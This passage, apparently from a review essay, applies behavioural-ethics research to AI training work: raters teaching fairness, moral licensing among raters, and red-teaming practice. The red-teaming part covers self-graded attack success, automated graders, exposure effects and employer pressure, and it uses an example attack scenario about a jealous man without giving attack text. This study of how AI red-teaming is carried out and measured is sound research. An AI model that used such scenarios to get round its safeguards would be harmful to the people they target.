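One likely reason for the difference is who gains from what the machine learns. The die-roll machine cheated on the participant's behalf, while in the ultimatum game the participant received the unfair offers, and people readily condemn unfairness towards themselves. The 2025 experiments suggest that being treated unfairly in the moment can matter more than a later profit, since participants kept rejecting low offers even when a submissive AI would have made them money.

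Self-interest seems to matter more in other research. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, studied people whose decisions about sharing money would train an algorithm that affected a future group. Participants who knew this chose equal splits more often, but only when the algorithm might later harm them too. This is hard to reconcile with the ultimatum game, where people who trained an AI for others were just as strict. Anger at mean offers could explain the difference. A person dividing money has nobody to be angry with, so may need some other reason to be generous.

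The moral issue was also easier to see in the ultimatum game, where an offer such as "I get $9 and you get $1" is plainly unfair. People seem to expect machines to be fair in such cases. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, a 2026 study, found that people considered an unfair offer even less appropriate from a machine acting for someone than from a human. The dial, by contrast, set accuracy against profit, and such business language may encourage ethical fading.

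But a visible victim may not be enough to keep people honest. In the tax experiment by Köbis and colleagues, the tax went to the Red Cross, which participants strongly supported, and every undeclared dollar reduced the donation. Participants still asked for some cheating in about 22% of their instructions, close to the quarter in the die-roll version, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

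The evidence is strongest for how explicit the act is, because a single experiment by Köbis and colleagues varied how people gave instructions. Vagueness helps people do things they would rather not admit to. People who refuse an unfair offer have nothing to hide, so a clear choice and a reminder in every round should not make them less fair and may make them fairer.

People's wish to think well of themselves could explain both results. With the dial, they could take up to 25 extra cents without quite lying. In the ultimatum game, they could give up about five cents and feel they had stood up for fairness. This fits the older idea that people protect a view of themselves as moral, but the explanation was devised after the results were known. It would be more convincing if people stopped teaching fairness once it became expensive, or stopped cheating with the dial once they had to describe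 in words what they wanted the machine to do.

### The landlord and the paid rater

Suppose a landlord wants to keep a tenant's deposit even though the flat was left clean, and she asks a chatbot for a letter. One answer is a letter with invented cleaning charges. Another explains that she can deduct only real costs.

A paid rater who compares these answers has nothing to gain from the deposit. If the ultimatum-game results carry over, knowing that the label will train an AI should make this rater favour the honest answer, perhaps more firmly than when advising a friend. Many raters could do the same. Their labels would then mislead a developer who wants to know what people ordinarily prefer, but may be more useful to one who wants to know what people think an AI should do. Treiman told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, in an article republished by Government Technology, that people who knew they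 were training a self-driving car might drive with special care, but that a perfectly careful car could be dangerous in a city where drivers often run yellow lights.

Raters who mean well won't always teach an AI system the same thing. Most people agree that $1 out of $10 is a mean offer, but Treiman and colleagues mention the long argument over whether a donated kidney should go to the patient who has waited longest, the youngest or the most urgent case. Raters who try hard to teach fairness on such a question may disagree more. Other people don't want to teach fairness at all. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and sexist messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours.

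Commercial rating may also weaken the urge to teach. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each participant's decisions counted in training an algorithm. When responsibility was spread across more people, participants chose more selfishly, and the trained algorithm favoured more selfish decisions too. A rater whose label is one of several hundred thousand has far less influence than a participant who imagines training an AI alone.

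The landlord, unlike the rater, stands to gain from a dishonest answer, so the die-roll results are the better guide to her behaviour. She would probably hesitate to write a rule telling the chatbot to invent charges for landlords. But giving the first answer a thumbs-up trains the chatbot to do much the same thing, and she can tell herself that she was only rewarding a well-written letter. A paid rater can also have a stake if one choice means less unpaid work, and can call that answer "better" without admitting to wanting to finish early.

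This prediction assumes that the landlord thinks about training. Many users who click a thumbs-up may only be expressing satisfaction. The simpler explanation for their clicks is that people like answers that suit them, not that they are using the machine to do something dishonest at a distance.

Nobody seems to have tested any of this with feedback on a language model, and no independent team appears to have repeated either the die-roll or the ultimatum-game experiments. The landlord's two answers would be enough for a first test. Researchers could pay some participants a bonus for every invented charge that the trained chatbot later persuaded a tenant to accept, and others a fixed fee. Within each group, half would click on the answer they wanted the chatbot to learn from, and half would write the rule it should follow. If an indirect choice makes cheating easier, participants with the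 bonus should favour invented charges more often when they click than when they write the rule, while those on the fixed fee should choose much the same either way.

If training does leave a habit behind, it could also affect how developers test their models. A company might ask the same raters to produce training labels one week and report their personal preferences the next. The ultimatum-game participants kept rejecting low offers after they had stopped training the AI, so these raters might keep choosing the answers they think a chatbot ought to give. The company would then be testing its model against preferences that its own labeling task had helped create.

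## Moral licensing: whether good labels excuse later bad ones

The people who rejected unfair offers in order to train an AI kept rejecting them days after the training ended. Moral licensing is the opposite pattern, in which people behave less morally after behaving morally. If it applies to raters, someone who has flagged many harmful outputs will become more lenient towards the next ones. The evidence for licensing once looked solid, but larger studies and better statistics have since cast doubt on much of it.

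### Credits and credentials

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) reports three experiments with Princeton students. In the first, students judged five negative statements about women as right or wrong. Some read statements about "most" women, such as "Most women are not really smart", which are easier to reject than the same statements about "some" women, which the others read. Students who read the "most" statements rejected an average of 4.15 of the five, compared with 2.49 for those who read the "some" statements.

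The students then imagined running a cement company and rated whether a job negotiating with building contractors was better suited to a man or a woman, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no difference and higher scores favoured a man. Men who had read the blatant statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men who had read the milder ones and 4.6 for men who had read none. Women's answers did not differ between the groups.

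Monin and Miller also tested whether reading sexist statements was enough to make men more sexist. They asked another 39 men to rate how ambiguous the statements were, without accepting or rejecting them. These men showed no such effect, so rejecting the statements seems to have mattered.

In the second experiment, 132 students chose the best of five applicants for a consulting job. The outstanding candidate was a white man for some students and a white woman or a black man for others. Students who had been able to choose the woman or the black man were then more inclined to say that a different job suited a man or a white person better (4.8 against 4.4). The third experiment, with 30 people, added a second experimenter who apparently didn't know about the first choice. The effect was almost as large as with a single experimenter, and Monin and Miller took this as a sign that people were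 partly reassuring themselves. Each condition had only about ten people, so this is weak evidence for that conclusion.

Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, set out two explanations for licensing. In the first, a good deed earns moral credits, which raise a person's self-image above the level at which they feel comfortably moral, so they can do something slightly wrong and still feel moral. In the second, a good deed provides moral credentials, evidence of good character that leads the person to interpret their next act as not wrong. Credentials fit the definition of bounded ethicality better, because a person using credits may know that the second act is wrong.

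A rater might spend the morning flagging thirty racist jokes, then review a chatbot's answer to a shopkeeper who wants to reduce theft. The chatbot suggests watching teenagers from one particular neighbourhood. If the morning's work gives the rater moral credentials, they think the advice can't be prejudiced, because someone who caught so many racist jokes would have noticed. If it gives them moral credits, they may see the prejudice and let it go, or may neglect an unrelated duty, such as checking a reference. Credentials should therefore produce leniency only in ambiguous cases of the same kind of harm, while credits could also excuse a clear lapse of a different kind.

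Leniency would distort ratings most when raters score one response at a time. When raters compare two answers, they would be lenient toward both, so the effect would partly cancel out, although a useful but harmful answer could still benefit more than a harmless one.

### How the evidence shrank

Psychologists often express the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If raters' harm scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, a *d* of 0.31 is a gap of about six points. A random member of the licensed group would then be more lenient than a random member of the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if licensing had no effect. Some researchers report *g*, which is almost the same but corrects for small samples.

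The figure of 0.31 comes from *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015), which pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants. Published studies in the review tended to have larger effects than unpublished ones, which is a warning sign of publication bias. If journals mostly accept positive results and researchers leave the rest unpublished, the average of the published studies will be too high. Small studies make this worse because they usually need a large effect, whether real or due to chance, to reach statistical significance.

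Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for publication bias using a slightly larger collection of studies. They first had to fix errors in the data. One effect of about 0.5 had been entered twice, as 3.2 and 3.5, because the original paper had reported standard errors as standard deviations. After these fixes, 76 results remained, with an average effect of 0.27.

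Kuper and Bott then applied two corrections for publication bias. In the first, they used the way effects change as studies become more precise to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, which gave −0.05 (95% interval −0.26 to 0.16). In the second, they estimated how often non-significant results went unpublished and adjusted the average accordingly, which gave 0.18 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.29). An effect between 0.06 and 0.16 would be compatible with both. They suspected that even 0.18 was too high, because the second estimate fell to about 0.05 or lower when they assumed that near-significant results were also easier to publish. They had not planned that analysis in advance, so it is only suggestive.

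Large replications have mostly been discouraging too. A many-laboratory project with 3,134 people reproduced Monin and Miller's effect, but with an effect size of 0.15 instead of the original 0.87. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated the second experiment with 932 Americans recruited online. The effect was close to zero for ethnicity (0.02 to 0.08) and reversed for gender (−0.50 to −0.38), so people who'd had the chance to choose a woman were less inclined to favour a man afterwards. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* concerned a different experiment, in which people who wrote about their own good qualities gave less to charity. None of the attempts, the largest with 940 people, found the effect.

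Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, retested 25 findings, usually with two and a half times as many participants as the original. They drew the studies at random from those that could run online, because choosing famous experiments could give a misleading picture of a field.

| | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency (good behaviour leads to more good behaviour) | 4% | 20% |
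| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

Most of the original studies were too small to reliably detect effects of the size found in the replications. The median study had only an 11% chance of doing so. The audit covers only online studies, so its findings may not apply more widely if licensing depends on the presence of other people.

Ferguson and colleagues found that licensing may still occur in a narrower form. Earlier reviews had left out experiments whose designers didn't expect licensing, which probably tilted the results in its favour. Ferguson and colleagues included them and pooled 217 results from 31,242 people. Licensing was reliable only when researchers measured whether people later did something bad, such as cheating (*g* = 0.25), not when they measured whether people did less good, such as giving less to charity. In studies that followed a small request for help with a larger one,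 people who had agreed to the first were more likely to agree to the second (*g* = −0.44, where a minus sign means consistency). One of the few licensing effects to survive Donnelly and colleagues' audit also involved a bad act, under-reporting income.

It's unclear whether a lenient label counts as failing to do good or as doing something bad. A rater who leaves a "harmful" box unticked has failed to do something good, while one who has to click "safe" on a response they have doubts about has done something closer to a bad act. If the pattern carries over to labelling, licensing should be more likely in the second case, although both produce the same entry in the data. This inference is untested, and Ferguson and colleagues say that current theories don't readily explain the pattern it relies on.

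### Does a logged rater count as watched?

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, suggest that some studies find licensing and others don't because the effect may depend on whether people are being watched. They pooled 155 results from 21,770 people and sorted 119 of the results by whether anyone was watching. After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 when people were explicitly observed, and the evidence favoured a real effect by about nine to one. When they were not, the effect was −0.01, and the evidence favoured no effect by about the same ratio.

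Rotella and colleagues conclude that licensing is mainly about reputation. A person who has impressed an observer can relax a little, because keeping a good reputation takes less effort than earning one. They add that people need not be aware of doing this, so it could still be a form of bounded ethicality. But this explanation differs from Monin and Miller's idea that people are reassuring themselves, and it does not fit well with Monin and Miller's third experiment, in which the second experimenter had seen nothing to be impressed by. Results from other experiments on audiences conflict. Ferguson and colleagues cite one in which licensing appeared only when both acts were public and another in which it appeared only when the later act was private.

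The figure for observed people is uncertain because it rests on 11 results from 546 people, and its interval runs from 0.00 to 0.79. Rotella and colleagues note that the 11 results agreed well with one another and that the finding held in most of their checks. But a typical study in this group had about 25 people per condition and would have detected a true effect of 0.51 less than half the time. Eleven results also provide little data for a correction for missing studies. And since nobody randomly assigned whole experiments to be observed or unobserved, some other difference between them could explain the gap.

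A rater working alone at home looks like an unobserved participant, although the vendor stores every label and a reviewer may read some of them. Rotella and colleagues' coding scale counts people as explicitly observed if they are "aware their responses would be seen", which could describe any rater who knows that the labels are stored. In practice, the coders counted people taking part alone online as unobserved, even though those people presumably knew that researchers would store and read their answers. Contact with a person distinguished the observed group, whose members, for instance, answered the experimenter directly or received feedback on their responses.

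Logging alone is therefore probably not enough for the observed experiments to apply. They are a better guide to a rater whose reviewer comments on each batch, especially if the same reviewer has praised that rater's earlier work. According to the reputation account, such a rater should become more lenient after proving reliable, and less so when a new reviewer takes over. But a reviewer can also catch lenient labels, which gives the rater a reason to stay strict. For all other raters, the best guess from this evidence is that flagging harmful outputs has little or no licensing effect.

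### Other reasons for growing lenient

A vendor might still find that raters flag fewer harmful responses as a shift goes on. Licensing could cause this, but so could other things, such as strain from the work and, most obviously, fatigue. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines records of people who each sorted 200 images into ten classes. Accuracy averaged 94.9%, but 18 people lost more than ten percentage points between the first half of the session and the second. Some had paid little attention throughout. One who passed the attention checks was nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. Licensing can't explain these declines, because sorting images correctly gives people no moral credit.

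Tired raters can also start repeating the same label. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts over several batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at first to 1.7 to 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, though the trend was weak for one of them. If most responses in a batch are safe, a rater who repeats labels will pass the occasional harmful one, which looks exactly like leniency. A batch of mostly harmful responses would distinguish the two, because the same rater should then start flagging harmless ones.

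Contrast is harder to tell apart from licensing. After ten recipes for explosives, a rude remark can seem too mild to flag. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed a tendency to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row. That is one person's impression, but the paper also cites earlier reports of order effects in labelling emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) found that the layout of a task affected hate speech labels, and suggested that order and fatigue might too. The annotators in these studies labelled ordinary text, so the evidence applies to AI outputs only by analogy, though the tasks are similar.

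Contrast and licensing both predict leniency after a run of harmful responses, but contrast requires only that the rater saw those responses, whereas licensing requires that the rater did something good about them. A study could separate the two by having some raters read harmful responses without labeling them as harmful, much as 39 men in Monin and Miller's study read the sexist statements without rejecting them.

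A rater who has flagged six responses in a row may also feel that a safe one is due. This is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. Its effect should depend on the last few items, while moral credits or credentials earned over a whole morning should still affect ratings after a short break in the run.

The model's record can matter as well as the rater's. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* discusses people who excuse someone's bad behaviour because that person behaved well before. If raters treat a chatbot the same way, twenty good answers should make them more forgiving of the next one. Ordinary licensing, which depends on the rater's own record, instead predicts the most leniency after many bad answers, because those give the rater something to flag.

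### The size of a test

The prediction that flagging makes raters lenient is still an untested inference. None of the licensing studies described here tested people who rate AI outputs, and none of the labelling studies varied how many harmful items a person had flagged. Existing preference data can't easily be used to test the prediction either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that these datasets often include timestamps, but they identify individual raters unreliably and usually lack any history of what each rater saw before.

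The simplest test would randomly assign raters to flag either many harmful responses or few, then have both groups score the same borderline responses. Researchers commonly aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect (the threshold). Each group then needs about 15.7/*d*² people, where *d* is the difference between the groups' average scores in standard deviations. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the power.

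| Effect size | Source of the estimate | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | Rotella and colleagues, observed people, corrected | 60 |
| 0.31 | Blanken and colleagues, all studies, uncorrected | 163 |
| 0.18 | Kuper and Bott, higher corrected estimate | 485 |
| 0.13 | Rotella and colleagues, unobserved people, uncorrected | 929 |

The number of raters a test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many raters. The 91 studies that Blanken and colleagues pooled averaged about 81 participants, which is about a quarter of what a two-group test needs even if the true effect is 0.31.

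Donnelly and colleagues recommend designs in which each person takes part in every condition. Some raters are always stricter than others, and comparing each rater with themselves removes that difference. The number of raters needed is then about 15.7 × (1 − *r*)/*d*², where *r* is the correlation between a rater's average scores in two sessions. For an effect of 0.18, that is 97 raters if the correlation is 0.8 and 242 if it is 0.5, instead of 969. Raters are often inconsistent on single items, so each session would need enough borderline responses to give a stable average.

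Each rater could work three sessions of equal length on different days, in random order. In one, they would judge whether responses were harmful, and most would be. In another, they would make the same judgement about mostly harmless responses. In the third, they would see mostly harmful responses but judge only the grammar. Every session would then include a few plainly harmless responses, to break any run, and end with borderline ones that the rater would score for harm. Matched sets of borderline responses would rotate between sessions so that no set always followed the same task.

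Licensing predicts the lowest harm scores after the session in which the rater flagged many responses. If contrast is responsible, scores should be just as low after the grammar session. Fatigue should affect scores about equally after all three sessions. Each response would come from a different, unnamed model so that raters could not form a view of any one model's record.

A rater's strictness may change between days, as *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) illustrates. Two people marked passages from research papers as annoying or not, in random order. Each saw 80 hidden repeats, and they kept their original label on 61 and 67 of them. In one group of papers, one person's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0%, but the rate was flat within each batch and all of the rise came between two batches labelled on different days. Starting every session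 of the licensing test with a few borderline responses would show how strict the rater was that day, before they had flagged anything.

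## Red-teaming: repeated exposure, self-graded success and who pays the tester

Raters mostly read harmful text that somebody else asked for, whereas red-teamers ask for it themselves. To find out whether a chatbot will help a jealous man frighten his former wife, a red-teamer has to write as that man, often for many turns, and then start again with a different story. Developers permit this because a successful attack exposes a fault they can fix. In some projects the red-teamer also decides whether the attack succeeded. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) note in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that crowdworkers in an early Anthropic project both carried out the attacks and judged whether they had worked.

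Behavioural ethics suggests three ways red-teaming could go wrong. Repeated exposure could dull red-teamers' judgement until they no longer recognise a harmful reply. Grading their own attacks could lead them to count failures as successes. Dependence on the developer could affect which faults they look for and which they report. Dulled judgement and dependence would make a system look safer than it is, while generous self-grading would make it look more dangerous. These errors could offset each other, so a reported success rate could be about right even if all three had affected it.

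There is little direct evidence on any of this. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) found few if any studies of red-teaming in research on how people work with computers, and noted that non-disclosure agreements often keep red-teaming work secret.

### Getting used to harm

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, ran four experiments on whether people overlook wrongdoing that worsens slowly. This paper is not one of Gino's four retracted papers, but other researchers need to confirm its results because of the misconduct findings against her, which she denies.

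Participants looked at photographs of a jar that held about $10 in coins and approved or rejected someone else's estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. One group saw ten rounds of accurate estimates, followed by a jump to about $14. The other group saw the estimates rise by about 40 cents a round until they reached that level. Both groups then judged the same six inflated estimates.

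In the first experiment, approvers earned 4% of every estimate they approved. Each approved estimate had a one-in-ten chance of being checked, and the approver was fined $5 if a checked estimate was badly wrong. Knowingly approving a badly wrong $14 estimate earned 56 cents and cost an average of 50 cents in fines, a gain of only 6 cents. Later experiments changed the pay.

| Experiment | What approvers earned | Approved after a gradual rise | Approved after a sudden jump |
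|---|---|---|---|
| First (76 people) | A share of each approved estimate | 52% | 24% |
| Third (73 people) | A share of each approved estimate | 56% | 32% |
| Third (75 people) | A fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| Fourth (65 people) | $1 for each correct verdict | 19% | 3% |

Gino and Bazerman conclude that people partly fail to notice misconduct that grows slowly. In the third experiment, participants who saw the gradual rise decided faster and, when they later filled in incomplete words, produced fewer words like "fraud". In the second, 74 people made their own estimates after seeing other people's. Those who had seen the gradual rise estimated that the jar held $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for those who had seen the jump.

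A simpler explanation is that the two groups had learned different things about jars of coins. One group learned what $10 looks like from ten accurate estimates, while the other received misleading estimates almost from the start. People who honestly thought the jar held more than $10 would approve more of the inflated estimates and have less reason to suspect fraud. This explanation also fits the fourth experiment, in which participants earned money only by being right.

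Either explanation could apply to red-teamers. If each new version of a chatbot is slightly more willing to help the jealous man, a red-teamer who has tested every version may pass a reply that a newcomer would report. If the red-teamer has only lost track of the standard, reviewing old replies with agreed grades should restore it. But red-teamers look for faults, which most of the approvers had no reason to do, so the effect may be weaker in red-teaming.

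The psychologist Daniel Effron found a similar effect without any gradual change. In *The moral repetition effect* (2022), he reported seven experiments with more than 3,000 participants, who judged a wrongdoing less unethical if they had read the same description of it before. Repetition seemed to weaken their emotional reaction, and the effect disappeared when he told them to judge by reason instead of emotion. In a later study with Raunak Pillai and Lisa Fazio, 607 people received text messages with headlines about corporate wrongdoing. After 15 days they rated these wrongdoings as less unethical than ones they had not seen.

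Effron's participants reread identical descriptions, but red-teamers usually see material that is similar rather than identical. The closest match is a red-teamer who gives the same request to each new version of a model and gets much the same reply. Written grading criteria might protect this person's judgement, as Effron's instruction to use reason did for the participants.

All of this evidence comes from other settings, but if exposure does dull judgement, very few people could affect a lot of data. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers on Anthropic's early models. About 50 of them made around 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each.

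### Guilt and distress

Some red-teamers report distress rather than numbness. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research and press reports to collect accounts of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and moral injury. Moral injury is the lasting guilt or shame that can follow when people commit, fail to prevent or witness something that violates their deepest moral beliefs.

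Pendse and colleagues argue that writing as an aggressor can do a kind of damage that reading violent text does not. Their evidence comes mainly from people who caused real harm. American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each had seen. Red-teamers know they are talking to a machine, but Pendse and colleagues also describe a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a character they knew was not real. The participants still showed physical signs of stress, though weaker ones when the character communicated only by text, as most chatbots do.

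A red-teamer who feels guilty still sees the moral side of the work, so ethical fading can't be universal. But she may still grade inaccurately. If she feels awful about the threats she wrote as the jealous man, she may find the chatbot's reply mild by comparison and pass it.

Pendse and colleagues also cite a survey of 188 content moderators, people who review harmful posts for online platforms. Those who saw distressing material more often reported more distress. This counts against the idea that exposure simply numbs people, but the survey didn't measure how well the moderators judged.

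Anthropic's early workers seem to have been comfortable. Ganguli and colleagues report that the attackers enjoyed the task. The researchers also surveyed the people who reviewed the attacks and received 49 responses from 15 reviewers. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 0.31 for feeling upset and 0.24 for feeling ashamed. The reviewers received content warnings, could skip conversations and earned at least $20 an hour regardless of how many they finished. The survey was optional and came from the people paying them, so reviewers may have withheld or softened some complaints.

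Conditions were worse for many of the 17 people in China interviewed for *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), all of whom did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Most of their organisations offered no formal psychological support, and colleagues relied on one another. One interviewee felt responsible for harming colleagues' mental health. A woman at a technology company said managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women after men complained of its effects on their lives. Managers apparently thought women were less likely to leave.

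Departures like these could make a team more lenient even if exposure changed nobody's judgement. If the people most disturbed by harmful text leave or move to other work, those who remain may always have been the least troubled by it. Nobody seems to have tested this. A developer could ask red-teamers to grade a hidden set of old replies when they join and again every few months, and keep the grades of those who later leave. If each person's grades stayed the same while the team's average became more lenient, departures rather than exposure would explain the change.

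### Grading one's own attacks

The attackers in Ganguli and colleagues' study rated their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation, and by their own account about 35% of attacks worked. The researchers then had three other people rate each of 1,000 attacks on the same scale. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

Agreement (kappa) among the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. Four people form six pairs, three of which include the attacker. If kappa is roughly the average across pairs, agreement between an attacker and a reviewer on success or failure was only about 0.43.

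The agreement figures are direct evidence that attackers judged success somewhat differently from the people who reviewed their work, but they don't show who was more generous. Attackers may have overrated themselves because they wanted to feel competent or get more work, though they had no immediate financial reason to, since pay did not depend on success. They may also have spotted help for the jealous man that a reviewer missed, because they knew what they had been trying to get. Judging some replies required expertise that neither group had. For example, Ganguli and colleagues were unsure how crowdworkers could judge instructions for making a drug without knowing chemistry.

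One of the study's main findings also depended on the grader. The attackers' ratings showed no clear relationship between a model's size and how easy it was to attack, but by a reward model's scores, models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. The reward model was not independent, because it had learned from the same workforce. The red-teamers were also raters who chose the more harmful of two replies at every turn, and their choices became training data.

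Researchers could test whether attackers inflate their own grades by asking them to grade some of their own conversations and some of other people's, then having the same reviewers grade both sets. An attacker with generous standards would score both sets higher than the reviewers did. If an attacker overrated only their own attacks, the gap would be larger for their own conversations.

Later projects have separated attacking from grading. In *STAR*, a Google DeepMind project (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people attacked a model and 286 graded the 8,360 resulting conversations. Only 313 people took part, so most did both jobs, but nobody saw the same conversation twice. Two graders scored each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their scores. If their scores differed by two points or more, a third person read both explanations and gave a separate verdict.

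Graders still disagreed after the attackers were removed. On a measure similar to kappa, agreement was 0.50 for the full scale and 0.47 for a simple yes or no. Some graders excused a harmful reply because they blamed the attacker for tricking the model into it. Others disagreed about whether a fictional story with a harmful stereotype broke the rules. The third person to grade typically weighed the first two graders' explanations instead of picking a side, and Weidinger and colleagues thought highly of this reasoning. Without an agreed answer to compare the verdicts with, it is hard to say whether this made them more accurate.

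Ratings depended somewhat on who the graders were. When an attack aimed to produce hate speech about a particular group, members of that group said the model had broken the rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other people. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap small enough to be chance. Differences in experience could explain the hate-speech result without any self-interest. Still, it shows that a panel can miss harms even when none of its members is grading their own attack.

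Many researchers now leave the grading to software. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes the use of AI systems as routine, both to write attacks and to judge whether they worked. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only 13 used human graders. They then applied eight automated graders from those papers to the same replies. For one type of attack on two older models, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the model and grader. One of the researchers, grading by hand, found rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models.

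The graders all agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, most of which were obvious failures. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the human grader had counted as successes. One grader made the first model look safer and another made it look less safe, but only the first difference was statistically reliable. The success rate also depended heavily on the cut-off. On one grader's scale of 1 to 5, it was 4.6% if a 3 or above counted as success and 1.3% if only a 5 did. Newer graders may agree more often, and one person's labels are not a firm standard for judging any of them.

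With automated grading, the attacker no longer decides whether an attack succeeded, but a person still has to choose the software and the cut-off. A researcher who wants a new attack to look powerful could prefer a lenient definition of success, and a developer who wants a model to look safe could prefer a strict one. Both could be sincere, because people's judgement becomes more self-serving when standards are vague. Standards often are vague. In Wan and colleagues' review, 23 of the 76 papers gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. The review did not examine why researchers chose their graders, so the idea that these interests influence the choice remains an untested inference.

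### Working for the company under test

Ren and colleagues' interviews are the best direct evidence on how employers affect red-teaming. One outsourced red-teamer said that by the fifth day of a test, the boss had hinted that they should let the "blue team" (the colleagues defending the system) win to avoid trouble later. Another described finding a serious weakness in a weather-forecasting system. Managers at first thought some of the team's false disaster reports could help promote the product, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop.

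Timing helps explain the pressure. Most interviewees said red-teaming began only after the software was built, sometimes just before release, when a serious fault is expensive to fix. Red-teamers also tend to have little power. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers.

These red-teamers knew what their managers wanted and resented it, so their stories are evidence of open pressure rather than bounded ethicality. Other interviews describe situations closer to bounded ethicality. At a social media company, four people each monitored a list of banned keywords, and their discussions never went beyond the lists. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the system repeat them. A reply that helped the jealous man find his former wife's new address might contain none of the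 listed words, so a red-teamer affected by ethical fading could miss it.

Familiarity with a model can also narrow red-teamers' search. One university researcher said that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look where they expect that training to have left faults. Paying for results may narrow the search as well, since Weidinger and colleagues warn that rewarding easily identified harms can draw red-teamers towards the same obvious faults and leave others unexplored.

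A study of seventeen people in one country can't show how common these pressures are, and several of the participants were university researchers with no product to defend. Companies also don't always want favourable results. Gillespie and colleagues point out that business customers want reliable chatbots, which gives developers a strong commercial reason to find faults before release. One interviewee's company sent a counsellor to help users who showed signs of distress while testing its therapy chatbot.

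Ganguli and colleagues wrote that most organisations that do red-teaming have strong reasons to keep the results private, because they can be embarrassing or sensitive. Developers have also had considerable control over what the public learns from outside testers. OpenAI told a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it reported their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant".

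Two companies loosened that control in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own staff. It compared the METR employees to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

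In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

These terms make it harder for a company to suppress a report, but they do less to limit its influence over what the assessors look for, since OpenAI has a say in the scope. The comparison with bank examiners is also generous. Those examiners work for public authorities with legal powers, while METR is there by agreement, and even an assessor that takes no fee depends on the company for access.

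Redactions are a further problem because readers can't judge passages they can't see. METR has tried to address this by explaining how the missing material affects its conclusions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions except where noted. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of an Anthropic risk report, the reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had left out of the public version and tried to mark every conclusion that relied on non-public evidence.

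Such statements are useful, but readers have to trust the assessor's judgement of what matters. The auditor experiments suggest that people can favour a client while sincerely trying to be accurate. Assessors who work beside a company's staff may also come to see problems as the staff do. Whether this happens to AI assessors is unknown.

Outside assessors also need employees to speak frankly to them, so a dispute at OpenAI bears on the assessors' independence. On 9 October 2026 the company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

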